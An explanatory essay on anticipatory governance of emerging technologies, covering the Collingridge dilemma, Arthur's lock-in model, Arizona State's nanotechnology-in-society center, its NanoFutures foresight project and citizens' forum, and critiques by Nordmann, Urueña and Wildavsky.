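# Anticipatory governance of emerging technologies and its application to AI

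## The Collingridge dilemma and the framework's origin in nanotechnology

Anticipatory governance is a framework for managing new technologies early, while changing their course is still practical. The political scientist David Guston and his colleagues developed it at Arizona State University, in a center that the US government funded from 2005 to study the social side of nanotechnology, the engineering of materials and devices at the scale of atoms. They tried to build skills and working habits, among both scientists and the public, that would let a society respond well to several possible futures. They were not trying to forecast what nanotechnology would do. Scholars and policy bodies have since applied the framework to other fields, including artificial intelligence.

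### Collingridge's dilemma and his remedy

The framework responds to the Collingridge dilemma, a problem older than nanotechnology that David Collingridge set out in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). To avoid a technology's harms, he argued, people must know that the harms are coming and be able to change the technology, but they seldom have both the knowledge and the ability at once. While a technology is young, they can change it easily but know too little about its effects to justify doing so. By the time the effects are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

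Collingridge illustrated the dilemma with the car, an example Croy (1996) retells in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 manufacturers and lawmakers could easily have changed the car's design and the rules for its use, but nobody could have foreseen air pollution, lead in gasoline or the car's effects on social life. Today anyone can list those effects, but changing the car means changing many other things that now depend on it.

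Collingridge thought that most attempts to escape the dilemma aimed at better prediction, and that they were doomed. He took from the philosopher Karl Popper the view that any decision may turn out to be wrong and that none can ever be fully justified. Early in a technology's life, decision makers also cannot list all the possible outcomes. This condition is called ignorance, as distinct from risk, where they could list the outcomes and attach a probability to each. Under ignorance, they cannot calculate which option maximizes expected gain.

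Collingridge also had a more practical reason to distrust forecasts, which he called the hedging circle. Electricity planners assume generous growth in demand, just in case, and build power stations to match. Consumers then use more electricity because it is plentiful. The forecast comes true because the planners acted on it, and the electricity system grows larger and harder to replace.

Collingridge's remedy was to choose technologies that people can correct cheaply. He called a decision corrigible if people could discover a mistake quickly and fix it at little expense. When the cost of correction was unknown, he preferred options with low fixed costs, because less money would be lost if the choice proved wrong. He advised keeping several technical options alive and favored systems of many small units over a few large ones. His counterexamples included nuclear power, system-built tower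 blocks, large irrigation schemes and the US space shuttle. These all had long lead times, large units, high capital costs and a dependence on specialized infrastructure.

Collingridge admitted that this kind of flexibility is expensive, and Croy's main objection is that developers cannot know how much to spend on it. If nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution, nobody could estimate the cost of monitoring it either. A developer therefore could not tell which design would be cheapest to correct, or whether correction was worth paying for at all, since the mistakes might turn out to be trivial. Collingridge replied that flexibility is a feature of the system itself, which one can judge without knowing what will happen to it. He was partly right, since an engineer can read unit size, lead time and sunk capital off a plan and say which of two designs would be easier to abandon. But Croy seems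 to be right that deciding whether the easier one is worth the extra money requires some forecast. Croy's own, more modest rule is to make sure that at least some of the alternatives under development are corrigible.

### How lock-in raises the price of change

Collingridge explained the rising cost of change by "entrenchment", the growing dependence of technologies on one another. Economists use a closely related term, "lock-in", for when investment, habits, standards and markets make a technology costly to replace. The economist W. Brian Arthur developed the classic model of lock-in and first circulated it in a working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983). He recalls on his web page *Increasing Returns* that four leading journals turned it down over six years. It was published as *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*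 (1989).

In *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an outdated one. Users arrive one at a time, in random order, and each takes whichever technology offers more at that moment and keeps it. Half of them lean toward A and half toward B. Each technology becomes more valuable as more people adopt it, because its makers learn from experience or users benefit from sharing a standard. A user who leans toward B will therefore still choose A once A's lead in adopters exceeds a fixed threshold, which equals the user's preference for B divided by the value that each earlier adopter adds.

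Suppose, for example, that users of the second kind prefer B to A by 6 units, and that each earlier adopter of a technology adds 0.5 units to its value for the next person. A lead of 12 adopters for A is worth 6 units, which exactly cancels that preference. Once A leads by more than 12, these users choose A as well, so every new adopter takes A and its lead can only grow.

A government that wants to win one such user back to B has to make up the difference, which is 4 units at a lead of 20 (20 × 0.5, less 6) and 44 units at a lead of 100. Reversing the whole trend costs more, because the government must pay one user after another until the lead has shrunk back to 12. Even if every newcomer leaned toward B, the total would be 18 units from a lead of 20 and 1,958 units from a lead of 100, more than a hundred times as much for a lead five times as large.

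Arthur concluded that small accidents in the order of arrival can decide which technology wins, so even an observer who knows users' preferences fully cannot predict the winner. He also concluded that the winner need not be the better technology, and that a small tax or subsidy loses its effect once lock-in has set in, which makes timing critical. His best-known case is the QWERTY keyboard. Christopher Sholes arranged the keys that way in 1873 to keep the bars of his typewriter from jamming. Employers then bought the machines, typists learned the layout and teachers taught it, and it was still in use a century after jamming had ceased to be a problem.

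Arthur's paper also discusses the car, but its account fits poorly with Collingridge's. Gasoline engines seem to have gained their decisive edge over steam in North America between 1896 and 1898, when one or two gasoline designs were briefly ahead. If so, the choice of engine was already hard to change in 1908, the year Collingridge picked as early. Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, remark that he was never very specific about what "early" and "late" mean. This matters in practice because people inside the process may not notice that the period when change is easy has ended.

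Lock-in does not always happen. Arthur expected most ways of generating power to share the market, because their costs eventually rise with use (for instance, good sites for dams run out). Two technologies can also coexist if the gains from further adoption level off. So the dilemma is most severe where each new user makes the leading technology more attractive.

### The framework's ancestry

The Arizona researchers described their task in these terms. In *Negotiating Plausibility*, Selin cites both Collingridge and Arthur and concludes that neither prediction nor waiting is enough, and that people have to examine a technology before lock-in narrows their choices. The methods the researchers proposed for doing this had a longer history.

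*The Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies* (Guston 2010) begins that history with Detlev Bronk, a scientist and later president of the National Academy of Sciences. In 1945 Bronk urged Congress to let the planned National Science Foundation fund social science as well as natural science. He testified that the two kinds of scientist should work "hand-in-hand" to solve some problems as they arose and prevent many others. The attribution is not quite settled, because Guston and a co-author had earlier traced nearly the same sentence to a National Research Council report, which John Steelman took up in *Science and Public Policy*, a 1947 government report. The foundation did come to fund social scientists, but within their own disciplines, and the collaboration Bronk had in mind did not follow.

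A second precursor of anticipatory governance is the "anticipatory democracy" of the futurist Alvin Toffler, who prescribed it in *Future Shock* (1970) as a response to the challenges of the future (Bezold 2010, *Anticipatory Democracy and Aspirational Futures*). Bezold's shortest definition, quoted in Action Foresight's *Anticipatory Democracy (AD)*, is a process for "combining citizen participation with future consciousness". Guston suggests that the two ideas are related but does not claim that one came directly from the other; the phrase "anticipatory governance" hardly occurs in the literature before 2001. In an essay for Zócalo Public Square, he writes that his group shares Toffler's hope for a more intimate democracy but differs in the role it gives experts, concentrating on two-way conversation between citizens and specialists.

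The immediate predecessor is a research program that Guston and Sarewitz (2002), in *Real-time technology assessment*, proposed. Technology assessment is the study of how a technology will affect society, and from 1974 to 1995 the US Congress had an office for it. That office advised legislators on how to respond to technologies that scientists and companies were already developing, and it had little contact with the people doing the research. Guston and Sarewitz wanted social research to run alongside the science from the outset and to feed back into it. Their program had four parts:

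- Case studies of earlier innovations, as a source of analogies.
- Mapping of current research programs.
- Surveys and content analysis, to follow how knowledge and attitudes change and to give early warning of problems.
- Scenarios and focus groups, to explore possible outcomes and draw out people's values.

Guston and Sarewitz used nanotechnology as their test case. The US government was spending more than $400 million on it in fiscal year 2001 and promising sweeping benefits, while the technology entrepreneur Bill Joy warned of disaster from self-replicating machines. Guston and Sarewitz argued that a society does not need to decide in advance which vision is accurate. Building codes, land-use planning and emergency plans, for example, greatly reduce hurricane damage even though nobody can predict an individual hurricane far ahead. They also recommended making small, informed decisions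 and then closely observing the results. This is close to Collingridge's own position because both he and they drew on Charles Lindblom, the political scientist who defended policymaking by small steps.

In their 2002 paper, Guston and Sarewitz wrote that the growth of technology is "largely unpredictable, and thus not subject to anticipatory governance". Three years later, Guston's center opened with anticipatory governance as its aim. Guston had given "anticipatory" a new sense, since in 2002 the word still implied knowing what was coming, and technology had become no more predictable.

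### The 2003 act and the Arizona center

The 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act turned these ideas into a funded program. President George W. Bush signed it in 2003, giving legal authority to a national research initiative that had begun under Bill Clinton in 2000. Guston lists four provisions on the social side of the research. The act set up a research program on nanotechnology's societal dimensions, required the National Science Foundation's large nanotechnology centers to address the societal implications of their work, called for integrating societal concerns into the technical research, and required regular public input into decisions about that research.

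The last two were unusual. The Human Genome Project had paid for studies of its ethical, legal and social implications, but those studies were done somewhat apart from the genetics research. Stilgoe and Guston, in *Responsible research and innovation*, report that the successes and failures of that arrangement informed the nanotechnology program. But Congress did not define "integration", so the researchers who won the funding had to work out what it meant.

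The foundation asked for proposals in 2004. It planned to fund a single Center for Nanotechnology in Society with about $13 million, but then split the award. Arizona State's center (CNS-ASU) received $6.2 million for 2005–2010, and a second center, at the University of California, Santa Barbara, received $5 million. nanoHUB's *Toward Anticipatory Governance* dates the start of CNS-ASU to October 2005.

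With less than half the expected budget, Guston's team cut two of its four planned research themes: environmental health and safety, and equity and political economy. It kept the themes on privacy and security and on human identity and enhancement. The cut affected the center's topics more than its methods, which carried over largely intact from the 2002 program and included data-mining of publications and patents, opinion surveys, scenario exercises and studies inside laboratories. During the first five years, the team replaced the privacy and security theme with a revised version of the equity theme. The foundation later renewed the grant, bringing the total to about $13 million for 2005–2016, according to *David Guston*, a staff biography on the website of the university's Consortium for Science, Policy & Outcomes (CSPO). The university thus received roughly the sum first planned, but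 over more than twice the time.

### What Guston means by anticipation

*Anticipatory Governance of Nanotechnology*, a handbook chapter by Barben, Fisher, Selin and Guston (2008), gave the first full statement of the framework. Guston's later definition, which is the most widely quoted, describes anticipatory governance as a capacity, spread throughout society, to act on many kinds of input and so manage emerging technologies "while such management is still possible". That final phrase summarizes the Collingridge dilemma.

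Guston supports the definition with etymology. "Anticipate" comes from the Latin *ante* (beforehand) and *capere* (to take into possession), which is also the root of "capable" and "capacity". In this sense, to anticipate is to acquire an ability ahead of time, so he denies that the word is a synonym for "predict", "expect" or "foresee". The distinction does not depend on etymology, since a town with a good building code has prepared for a storm that no one has forecast.

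Guston chose the word "governance" just as deliberately. He argues that debates about new technologies tend to offer only two options, "doing" and "banning". He illustrates the first with the slogan of the 1933 Chicago World's Fair, "Science finds, genius invents, industry applies, man adapts", and the second with calls for a moratorium on nanotechnology research. His slides, *Anticipatory Governance* (2012), name the campaign groups ETC Group and Friends of the Earth. He places other options between the two: licenses, liability and indemnification rules, intellectual property, treaties, standards, testing, codes of conduct, research funding, tax credits, education and protest. Governments control only some of these, while courts, insurers, professional bodies and citizens control others. Guston also counts the laboratory as a place where governance happens.

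The capacity has three components. Foresight means developing and discussing several plausible futures. Engagement is a two-way exchange between researchers and the public about a technology's aims and effects. Integration means that social scientists or humanists work closely with the scientists and engineers who develop the technology. Guston's group holds that the three succeed only together, with each supplying what the others need.

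### Which half of the dilemma the framework eases

All three components are used early, mainly to ease the shortage of knowledge at that stage by giving people something to reason with before the facts are known. Genus and Stirling find the same emphasis in responsible innovation, the wider movement that grew partly out of anticipatory governance. Writers in that movement cite Collingridge most often on the lack of early information and discuss his advice on keeping technologies easy to change much less.

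Collingridge, by contrast, took early ignorance as given and tried to lower the cost of late correction. His remedy focused largely on the technology itself, including its unit size, its lead time and the capital sunk in it, whereas Guston's focuses on the people and institutions around it. In the invented example, Collingridge would look for an option that users could abandon cheaply even at a lead of 100. Guston would want the argument about A and B to take place before the lead reached 12, but his framework does nothing to reduce the 44 units.

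Liebert and Schmidt give one reason to think that enough can be known at that point to make the argument worthwhile. They argue that the dilemma assumes politicians control a technology from outside, after others have made it, and that the knowledge that matters is of its consequences. But researchers also shape a technology, and their purposes can be examined now. This is a fair defense of going into laboratories, but it covers only part of the problem, since the people building cars in 1908 did not intend to cause smog. Some critics go further and argue that the framework's closeness to science makes it complicit in science's hubris. *Understanding 'anticipatory governance'* (2014) responds to this charge.

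The two remedies are compatible, and each could benefit from the other. Croy objected that nobody can decide how much flexibility to build in without some idea of what may need correcting. A good set of imagined futures partly meets this need, because a developer can use it to identify which effects to monitor and which design choices would be hard to undo. But it doesn't show how likely any of those futures is, so the developer still has to decide how much flexibility is worthwhile without knowing those odds.

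## Foresight without prediction

The Arizona center's main exercise in foresight was NanoFutures, a research project and public website that Selin describes in detail. It was meant to start a debate about nanotechnology products before anyone had made them. The researchers therefore needed a way to decide which imaginary products were worth debating, without claiming to know which ones would be made.

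### The three steps of NanoFutures

A team from several disciplines began by writing ten "scenes", short accounts of future products in the style of technical sales literature. The writers drew on claims in scientific papers, popular science and science fiction, and mixed products that seemed close with others that seemed far off. One scene, the disease detector, described a device that tracks the proteins in a person's body and warns of illness before symptoms appear. The scene explained only the technology, so readers had to work out for themselves what such a device might mean for insurers, say, or for people who feel well. The team wanted readers to decide which consequences matter. In a conventional scenario, the author has already made that decision by supplying a plot and a social setting.

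In the second step, which the team called vetting, scientists and engineers at the university checked the technical content of the scenes. They considered whether a scene was possible on current understanding, whether it captured what was interesting about the research, whether there was a better way to achieve the same function, and what changes would make it more plausible. For the detector, the main technical questions would be whether a device can detect the right proteins and whether the levels of those proteins change before a person feels ill.

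The scientists also suggested terms that colleagues at Georgia Tech used to search 4,700 publications and see who was already working on the relevant science. Then they drew up a roadmap for the product by working backward from the finished device to current research, listing the obstacles and estimating when somebody would overcome them.

Participants often objected that nobody was doing the work in question. The facilitator would then ask whether the device would work if researchers got past one particular hurdle, and the discussion went on from there. Selin gives the results for three scenes other than the detector:

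- A senior scientist and his laboratory approved at once a system that screens whole populations by sequencing the DNA in sewage.
- The team replaced a single memory chip in the brain with a network of chips, because scientists did not know where in the brain memory functions.
- An engineer rejected a tattoo whose magnetic ink the wearer could rearrange, since a magnet strong enough to move the particles would pull them out of the skin. He then calculated that the same effect would make a good removable tattoo, and the team accepted that version.

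The check caught a physical mistake, but the team struggled to find people to carry it out. It sent a mass mailing to scientists at its own university and delivered scenes by hand, with little result. An emailed invitation to focus groups led to only one session. Most of those who took part later already knew the center or had worked in science policy. A scene that passed had therefore satisfied a friendly minority, and skeptical colleagues might have judged it differently.

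For the third step, the team opened the website in May 2008. Visitors could criticize the scenes in a forum, or rewrite them on a wiki and add the missing social detail. The team invited alumni, members of an earlier citizens' forum, social scientists, campaign groups, nanotechnology enthusiasts and researchers with federal grants. Selin did not claim that this group represented the public. She wrote too soon after the launch to report what visitors said, so readers can learn much more from her account about how to build scenes than about what people do with them in public discussion.

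Selin also worried that a scene that reads like a sales brochure invites people to respond as customers, which may crowd out deeper thought about identity or religion. The team kept the format because it showed the technology in use, where ethical problems become concrete. Choosing the scenes was also difficult. A set of purely attractive products would have been propaganda, but balancing good scenes against bad ones meant that the researchers decided what counted as good. The website partly addressed this by letting visitors write their own scenes, though Selin concedes that the scenes already on the site would steer the conversation.

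### What plausibility leaves out

The team had neither a record of similar cases nor a reliable model of how the research would develop, so it could not give the disease detector a probability. It used a weaker test, which was whether informed people could find a good reason why the product would not work. Selin lists the meanings that "plausible" took on in practice, among them feasible, realistic, credible and defensible. She concedes that the test offers no proof and relies on agreement between separate checks. She defends it by comparing it with normal practice, in which scientists predict without evidence what more funding for their field will do for society.

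The center then studied the concept of plausibility and held an international workshop on it in November 2009. Guston reports an early conclusion that plausibility might complement, or even replace, probability when people compare several visions of the future.

Judging plausibility instead of probability discards information needed to set priorities. Suppose two products each depend on five independent breakthroughs. For one product each breakthrough has a 90 percent chance of success, and for the other 50 percent. The chance that all five succeed is about 59 percent for the first product and 3 percent for the second. Both could pass the vetting, because the facilitator's question assumes success at each hurdle. A funding agency with money to prepare for only one of them would learn nothing about which to choose. The method also can't be checked afterward the way a forecaster's record can,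 because a scene's failure to come true doesn't show that it was implausible.

The roadmaps also reintroduced prediction, because the scientists had to estimate when breakthroughs would occur. Barben and colleagues had linked roadmapping with forecasting when they explained what foresight was not.

Plausibility helps people expand the list of futures they consider, but is much less useful for narrowing it. In a commentary on embryo-like structures called iBlastoids, Nelson, Selin and colleagues, including Guston, admit that it is hard to identify what foresight should focus on. Later practice seems to be moving toward combining foresight with forecasting. *Anticipatory Data Governance in the Age of AI* (2026) considers only plausible futures and assigns no probabilities, but describes the two approaches as increasingly blended in one set of tools. Combining them seems sensible, since a group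 could use plausibility to decide which futures to consider and rough odds to decide how much to spend on each.

### The scenario workshops

The center also held three scenario workshops, each for a group that could act on the results. Guston describes the first as a partnership with a laboratory that was developing a real device similar to the disease detector, a tabletop machine to scan small amounts of blood, urine or saliva for signs of disease before symptoms appear. *The Future of Medical Diagnostics* (Selin, 2008) is the center's report on that workshop. The second was for an energy group about to enter a major competition for ways to turn sunlight into liquid fuel without living organisms. In the third, the center's researchers applied the method to themselves and imagined futures in which anticipatory governance played various roles.

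Guston writes that all three gave their participants useful strategic guidance, and that the scientists at the diagnostics laboratory changed the focus of their research as a result. If so, this is the kind of result the framework is meant to produce, a change of course while changing is still easy. But the claim comes from the center itself, and Guston does not describe the change or consider whether the laboratory would have made it anyway.

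### Nordmann's case against anticipating the future

In *If and Then*, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2007) criticized a habit of reasoning among ethicists who wrote about nanotechnology. They would begin with a mere possibility and end by treating it as a problem that needed attention now. In one of his examples, the "if" is a direct link between brains and machines, and the "then" is a threat to privacy from machines that read minds. Nordmann thought this wasted scarce attention that present technologies needed more.

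*Responsible innovation, the art and craft of anticipation* examines anticipatory governance and agrees that people should prepare, but denies that preparing requires even tentative knowledge of the future. Firefighters train for a plane crash at a nuclear plant, pilots practice engine failure in a storm, and learner drivers expect a child to follow a ball into the street. They all prepare for things that can happen in the world as they know it, because versions of those things have happened before. Emerging technologies, by contrast, come with the promise of a different world. To anticipate what mind reading would do to privacy, one would have to know how society will change before mind reading arrives, and nobody can know that. The Knight First Amendment Institute's essay *Anticipatory AI Ethics* accepts a similar limit and confines its method to worlds that people can reliably envision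 from current capabilities and institutions.

Nordmann adds that looking ahead can make people miss what is in front of them. His example is fracking, an old idea that surprised policymakers and technology assessors because they assumed that the latest science would determine the future energy supply. This is a fair criticism of how foresight groups choose their topics. The NanoFutures team, which searched scientific papers and science fiction for its scenes, was also unlikely to pick an old technique that was about to spread. The example is a weaker argument against imagining futures at all, since a workshop on energy could have included cheap gas from shale. Nordmann recommends historical study and close attention to the present, but he gives no case of people who foresaw fracking that way.

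He next argues that by the time a new technology is part of ordinary life, people will have changed along with it and will judge it differently, so present-day critics who condemn it on their behalf are being paternalistic. This is a good reason to be modest when judging, say, bionic eyes. But today's decisions shape the later world whether or not anyone considers their effects, and some harms, such as early death, would probably count as harms under almost any later set of values.

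Nordmann's most general charge is hubris. He thinks that technology assessors who try to solve the Collingridge dilemma by finding the right moment to step in want to control history. That would make them complicit in the outlook they ought to examine. He objects to the illusion that experts can engineer a fit between technology and society, because it reinforces the belief that social change starts in the laboratory and that the public needs specialists to prepare it for that change. He does not object to any intention the assessors may have to benefit society.

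Nordmann would have people treat imagined worlds as proposals and ask whether they want them, plausible or not, instead of trying to anticipate the future. NanoFutures was already close to this, since its website told visitors that the scenes were fiction and not predictions. Nordmann still considers it unnecessary to vet scenes for plausibility, but vetting partly remedies his 2007 complaint. For example, an engineer rejected the magnetic tattoo, which avoided a debate about a product that could not work.

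### Replies from Guston and Urueña

Guston replied in a 2013 book chapter, "Daddy, Can I Have a Puddle Gator?", which Nordmann quotes. He feared that an "ethical ostrich" who attends only to the present may help perpetuate its injustices, and he opposed any ban on speculative thinking. Guston thinks people exercise their freedom when they imagine futures, but Nordmann suspects that they are accepting that technology will decide what comes. In *The Pumpkin or the Tiger?* (2012), Guston had compared research to a jigsaw puzzle that works like the game in the film *Jumanji*, so that whatever the finished picture shows becomes real. This comparison makes preparation look urgent, but Nordmann would reject its premise because he denies that the future already lies half-formed in today's research.

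In *Understanding 'anticipatory governance'*, Guston addresses the charge of complicity and two other criticisms, that nanotechnology is too indistinct to govern and that the public knows almost nothing about it. He replies that anticipatory governance changes where people discuss technology and strengthens the voices of those who previously had no chance to offer their own visions. He grants that this may not fully solve the problem, but thinks it can help turn technology toward humane ends.

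This largely answers the charge of hubris, since people who hope to contribute to a better outcome are not claiming to control history. It answers the charge of complicity less well, because that reply depends on who takes part and whether they can reject a technology as well as adjust it. In NanoFutures, the researchers chose the opening set of products, and most of the invited groups already had some connection with the field. The suspicion of complicity has also persisted since the center closed. *The new spirit of technoscience* (Doezema and Frahm, 2023) places responsible innovation within a wider demand for a "social fix" for innovation.

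In *Responsibility through Anticipation?* (2022), the philosopher Sergio Urueña argues that Nordmann defines anticipation too narrowly. Urueña distinguishes four ways of using an imagined future and tests them against three of Nordmann's complaints: that anticipation makes one future seem fixed, draws attention away from the present, and creates an illusion of control.

| Mode | What people do with the imagined future | How far the complaints apply |
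|---|---|---|
| Predictive | Treat it as likely and prepare for it | Fully |
| Strategic | Take it as a target to reach or avoid, and plan a route | To a large extent, unless planners treat the target as provisional |
| Exploratory | Compare several futures to widen the choices | Less, depending on how organizers run the exercise |
| Critical-hermeneutic | Ask who produced the vision, on what assumptions and for what purpose | Hardly at all |

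Guston's group rejects the predictive mode, so the complaints apply least to what it says it does. NanoFutures was mainly exploratory, although its roadmaps belong with the strategic mode. Nordmann favors the critical kind of analysis but does not call it anticipation, so part of the disagreement is over a word. His complaints do not apply to critical analysis because it is about the present. It can expose a company's sales pitch, but it does not help a health service decide what to do if cheap early diagnosis arrives. Someone still has to imagine that future and take some of the risks that Nordmann describes. Urueña's test is also theoretical, and he accepts that only a close look at how people conduct a particular exercise can settle its value.

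### Wildavsky's case for resilience

A different objection is that societies do better to cope with dangers as they appear. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made this case in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He used "anticipation" to mean an attempt by a central authority to predict and prevent dangers, and "resilience" to mean the ability to deal with unexpected dangers once they are evident, or "learning to bounce back".

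Wildavsky argued that people can imagine far more dangers than will ever occur, so most of the money they spend on preventing them is wasted. But wealth, knowledge and flexible organizations help against almost any danger. He also pointed out that the same thing often brings both safety and harm. A vaccine injures a few people but protects many more, and a rule that forbids trials until someone proves them harmless would prevent it from saving those lives. He accepted anticipation where people can predict a danger well and know an effective remedy.

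Much of this criticism does not apply to Guston's framework, which has no central authority and makes no forecasts. The capacity it aims to build is spread through society, which is closer to what Wildavsky called resilience. Any waste was also small, since the center's entire budget was less than a thirtieth of what the government spent on nanotechnology in 2001 alone.

His argument does apply to what people learn from foresight. The participants in NanoFutures gained the kind of all-purpose resource he valued if they became better at handling surprises in general, but if they only learned about ten imaginary products, they were preparing for dangers that would mostly never come. The evidence on this is thin. One laboratory told the center that its session had helped students see where their work might lead, but Urueña notes that what people learn from foresight is often poorly monitored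 and assessed.

Resilience works only if a society survives its mistakes, notices them and can still correct them. Lock-in makes correction harder while people wait for evidence, and irreversible harm makes it impossible. If an engineered organism spreads through the wild and destroys a species, later learning will not bring the species back. Wildavsky's exception for predictable dangers does not solve this problem, because permanent harms can also be hard to predict.

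In such cases somebody has to act beforehand, and imagined futures can at least show where the point of no return might lie. But the lack of probabilities also matters most in these cases. A one-in-ten chance of permanent harm may justify giving up a useful technology when a one-in-a-million chance does not, and both dangers are plausible. Vetting could make things worse if the scientists discard a remote danger because it seems far-fetched. Without probabilities, a decision maker can still follow Collingridge's advice to prefer reversible options, but cannot tell how much benefit to give up for them.

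## Public deliberation and social scientists in the laboratory

In March 2008, before the NanoFutures website opened, the Arizona center used several scenes it had written for the site, including the disease detector, in the briefing for the National Citizens' Technology Forum. The forum was the center's largest exercise in public engagement. The center also placed social scientists and humanists in laboratories, where they could discuss similar questions with the people doing the research.

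### The National Citizens' Technology Forum

The forum was about human enhancement, the use of technology to extend a person's abilities, for example with a brain implant. In *National Citizens’ Technology Forum*, Hamlett, Cobb and Guston (2008) explain that they adapted the Danish consensus conference, in which a small panel of lay people studies a technology, questions experts and agrees on recommendations. The Danish Parliament's Board of Technology then passes the recommendations on to parliament. The United States is far larger than Denmark, so the organizers ran six panels at once, connected over the internet, at universities in New Hampshire, Georgia, Wisconsin, Colorado, Arizona and California.

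Seventy-four people completed the process. They first read a 61-page briefing that experts had checked, and met with their own panel for a weekend. All six panels then joined nine two-hour online sessions, and in some of these they questioned specialists in brain implants, nanotechnology, law, regulation and bioethics. At the end of the month each panel met for a second weekend and wrote a report that all its members could accept. Each participant received $500.

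The organizers did not seek a single national consensus, but the six reports overlapped a good deal:

| Panels (of six) | Recommendations and concerns |
|---|---|
| 6 | Effective regulation of enhancement technologies; more public information, including further citizen panels and teaching in schools |
| 5 | Fair access; funding for the treatment of disease before enhancement; safety monitoring and international standards; public and private investment |
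| 4 | A formal role for ethicists in decisions; protection of privacy; attention to what health insurance should cover |
| 3 | Concern about terrorist or military use; concern about environmental harm; the right to refuse enhancement |

The panels' agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among six separate studies would be, because the panels had read the same briefing and talked to one another online. They wanted the research to continue under conditions, so most of their recommendations fall between "doing" and "banning", a choice Guston considered too narrow.

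Participants filled in questionnaires before and after the forum. The share who were at least somewhat certain that the benefits of enhancement would exceed the risks fell from 82% to 66%, a net change of about a dozen people. The share who were worried rose from 65% to 80%, although 98% called themselves hopeful both times.

*Creating informed public opinion* (Cobb, 2011) reports participants' views on particular applications before and after the month of discussion. Support for an implant that catches disease early, much like the disease detector, stayed at 89%. Opposition to an implant that sends information from one brain to another rose from 30% to 51%, and opposition to bionic eyes with extreme zoom rose from 14% to 36%. Participants already preferred preventing illness to improving on good health, and the discussion strengthened that preference.

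### Who took part and who listened

The panels matched the national population well on sex and age but not on education or politics. About 31% of participants had been to graduate school, compared with 9% of the population, and 41% called themselves liberal, compared with 25%. Only 9% were Republicans, compared with 27% nationally. The organizers had recruited through newspaper and internet advertisements, and few Republicans applied.

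Powell, Colin and colleagues (2010), in *Imagining Ordinary Citizens*, criticize both the aim and the result of the recruitment. The organizers wanted "ordinary" people with no stake in the technology and, by implication, no strong views about it, but the people who came had relevant knowledge and opinions. Screening out people with a stake probably makes a discussion calmer, but it removes those most likely to question how the organizers have framed it.

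That framing caused trouble in the online sessions. *Beyond Engagement Exercises* (Powell, Delborne and Colin, 2011) draws on the session transcripts and on interviews with the panel in Madison, Wisconsin. In two early sessions, participants raised more than 40 comments or questions about risks to health, safety and the environment. The moderators repeatedly told them that these matters were too broad or off topic. The table's figure of three panels concerned about environmental harm may therefore understate how many participants cared about it.

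The online format also worked poorly. Only some participants could type at any one time, and most of the Madison panel found the sessions chaotic. All 13 people whose interviews survived had felt heard and comfortable in the face-to-face meetings, but only five said so without reservation about the online ones. One of the interviewers had helped to run the Madison meetings, which may have made people kinder about them. However, in the questionnaires from all six sites, the proportion who preferred to deliberate face to face also rose, from 33% to 70%.

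Participants also complained about the briefing. One panelist in New Hampshire objected that it did not clearly separate what was immediately possible from what was "pie-in-the-sky", and wanted experts to provide a timeline before the panels chose their priorities.

According to *The U.S. National Citizens' Technology Forum on Human Enhancement*, the forum had no formal link to any policymaker, although recruiters had told applicants that its purpose was to produce recommendations for policymakers. Guston arranged a briefing for the congressional nanotechnology caucus in March 2009, and the Colorado participants wrote an open letter to their representatives. Only one Madison interviewee clearly expected the report to have an effect, and several described the forum as a research project or an experiment on them. Across all six sites, Cobb found that participants left feeling more competent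 to take part in politics but slightly less likely to believe officials would listen.

### The objection from public ignorance

Some critics argue that consulting the public about nanotechnology is pointless because the public knows almost nothing about it. Before the forum began, 58% of its participants had indeed heard little or nothing about nanotechnology, and 55% had no opinion on whether the benefits of using it for enhancement would exceed the risks, so an ordinary opinion poll of such people would mostly collect guesses.

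Guston replies that the forum showed lay citizens reaching "discerning judgments" about emerging nanotechnologies. In the forum report, he and his co-authors add that average people can learn the important details of a complex issue if they have good information, access to experts and time to talk. On this view, the public's ignorance does not count against holding a consultation, provided it is organized properly.

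The questionnaires support the claim about learning. Participants answered an average of 4.0 of six factual questions correctly beforehand and 5.3 afterward. Cobb also devised a stricter score, from −6 to +12, which gave no credit for lucky guesses and deducted points for confident mistakes. On that scale the average rose from 3.7 to 9.0.

By the end, only 3% had no opinion on risks and benefits. The share of all respondents who thought the benefits would be greater doubled, from 23% to 46%, because more people had an opinion. Among those who had one, the share expecting greater benefits slipped from 51% to 47%, while the share expecting greater risks rose from 13% to 29%. Like the fall from 82% to 66%, these changes suggest more caution. The risk-benefit comparison is rough because 85 people answered beforehand and only 68 afterward, and those who dropped out were wealthier and more educated.

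Cobb also checked whether people had simply given in to the majority. If they had, each panel's average should have moved further in the direction it already leaned, and its members' answers should have become more alike. On the question of risks and benefits, one of six panels moved in that direction, and answers became more alike in one other. This is some evidence against group pressure, but the panels were small. Cobb also notes that few participants began with firm views, so a more divisive subject might have produced a different result.

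The questionnaires cannot show that deliberation caused any of these changes. The organizers did not select participants at random and had no comparison group that read the briefing without discussing it. Cobb accepts that a cheaper exercise might have worked as well.

The questionnaires also cannot show that people's judgments improved because they knew more. The knowledge scores did not explain who held which opinion or who changed their mind. Cobb's most likely explanation is that the facts tested had no logical bearing on the opinions, which seems right, since one question asked what a "transhumanist" is. People can help discuss whether the government should guarantee access to enhancements without a science lesson, because that is mainly a matter of values. But a score on six general questions is a poor measure of anyone's ability to judge a technical matter, such as whether a regulator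 could detect a dangerous implant.

So the objection does not hold against consulting people about values, provided they have time to understand what is at stake. But a decision maker still could not treat the panels' answers as the public's, because after a month of study the participants were no longer typical of people who had not studied the subject. Their reports suggest what similar people might think given the same opportunity, which is useful advice but is not public consent.

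### Fisher's midstream modulation

The forum dealt mostly with products that did not yet exist, whereas integration starts from decisions that scientists are already making. Erik Fisher, one of Guston's colleagues at Arizona State, calls his approach "midstream modulation". Governments and funders decide upstream which research to support, and regulators and users deal with the products downstream. The midstream is the research itself, in which scientists choose materials, methods and the next experiment. Modulation means adjusting these choices as the work proceeds.

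*Sociotechnical integration research*, a summary of the project that applied the idea, divides modulation into three stages. At the "de facto" stage, social and ethical factors already affect what scientists do, whether or not anyone remarks on it. At the "reflexive" stage, the scientists recognize those factors, and at the "deliberate" stage, they consider them more explicitly when making decisions.

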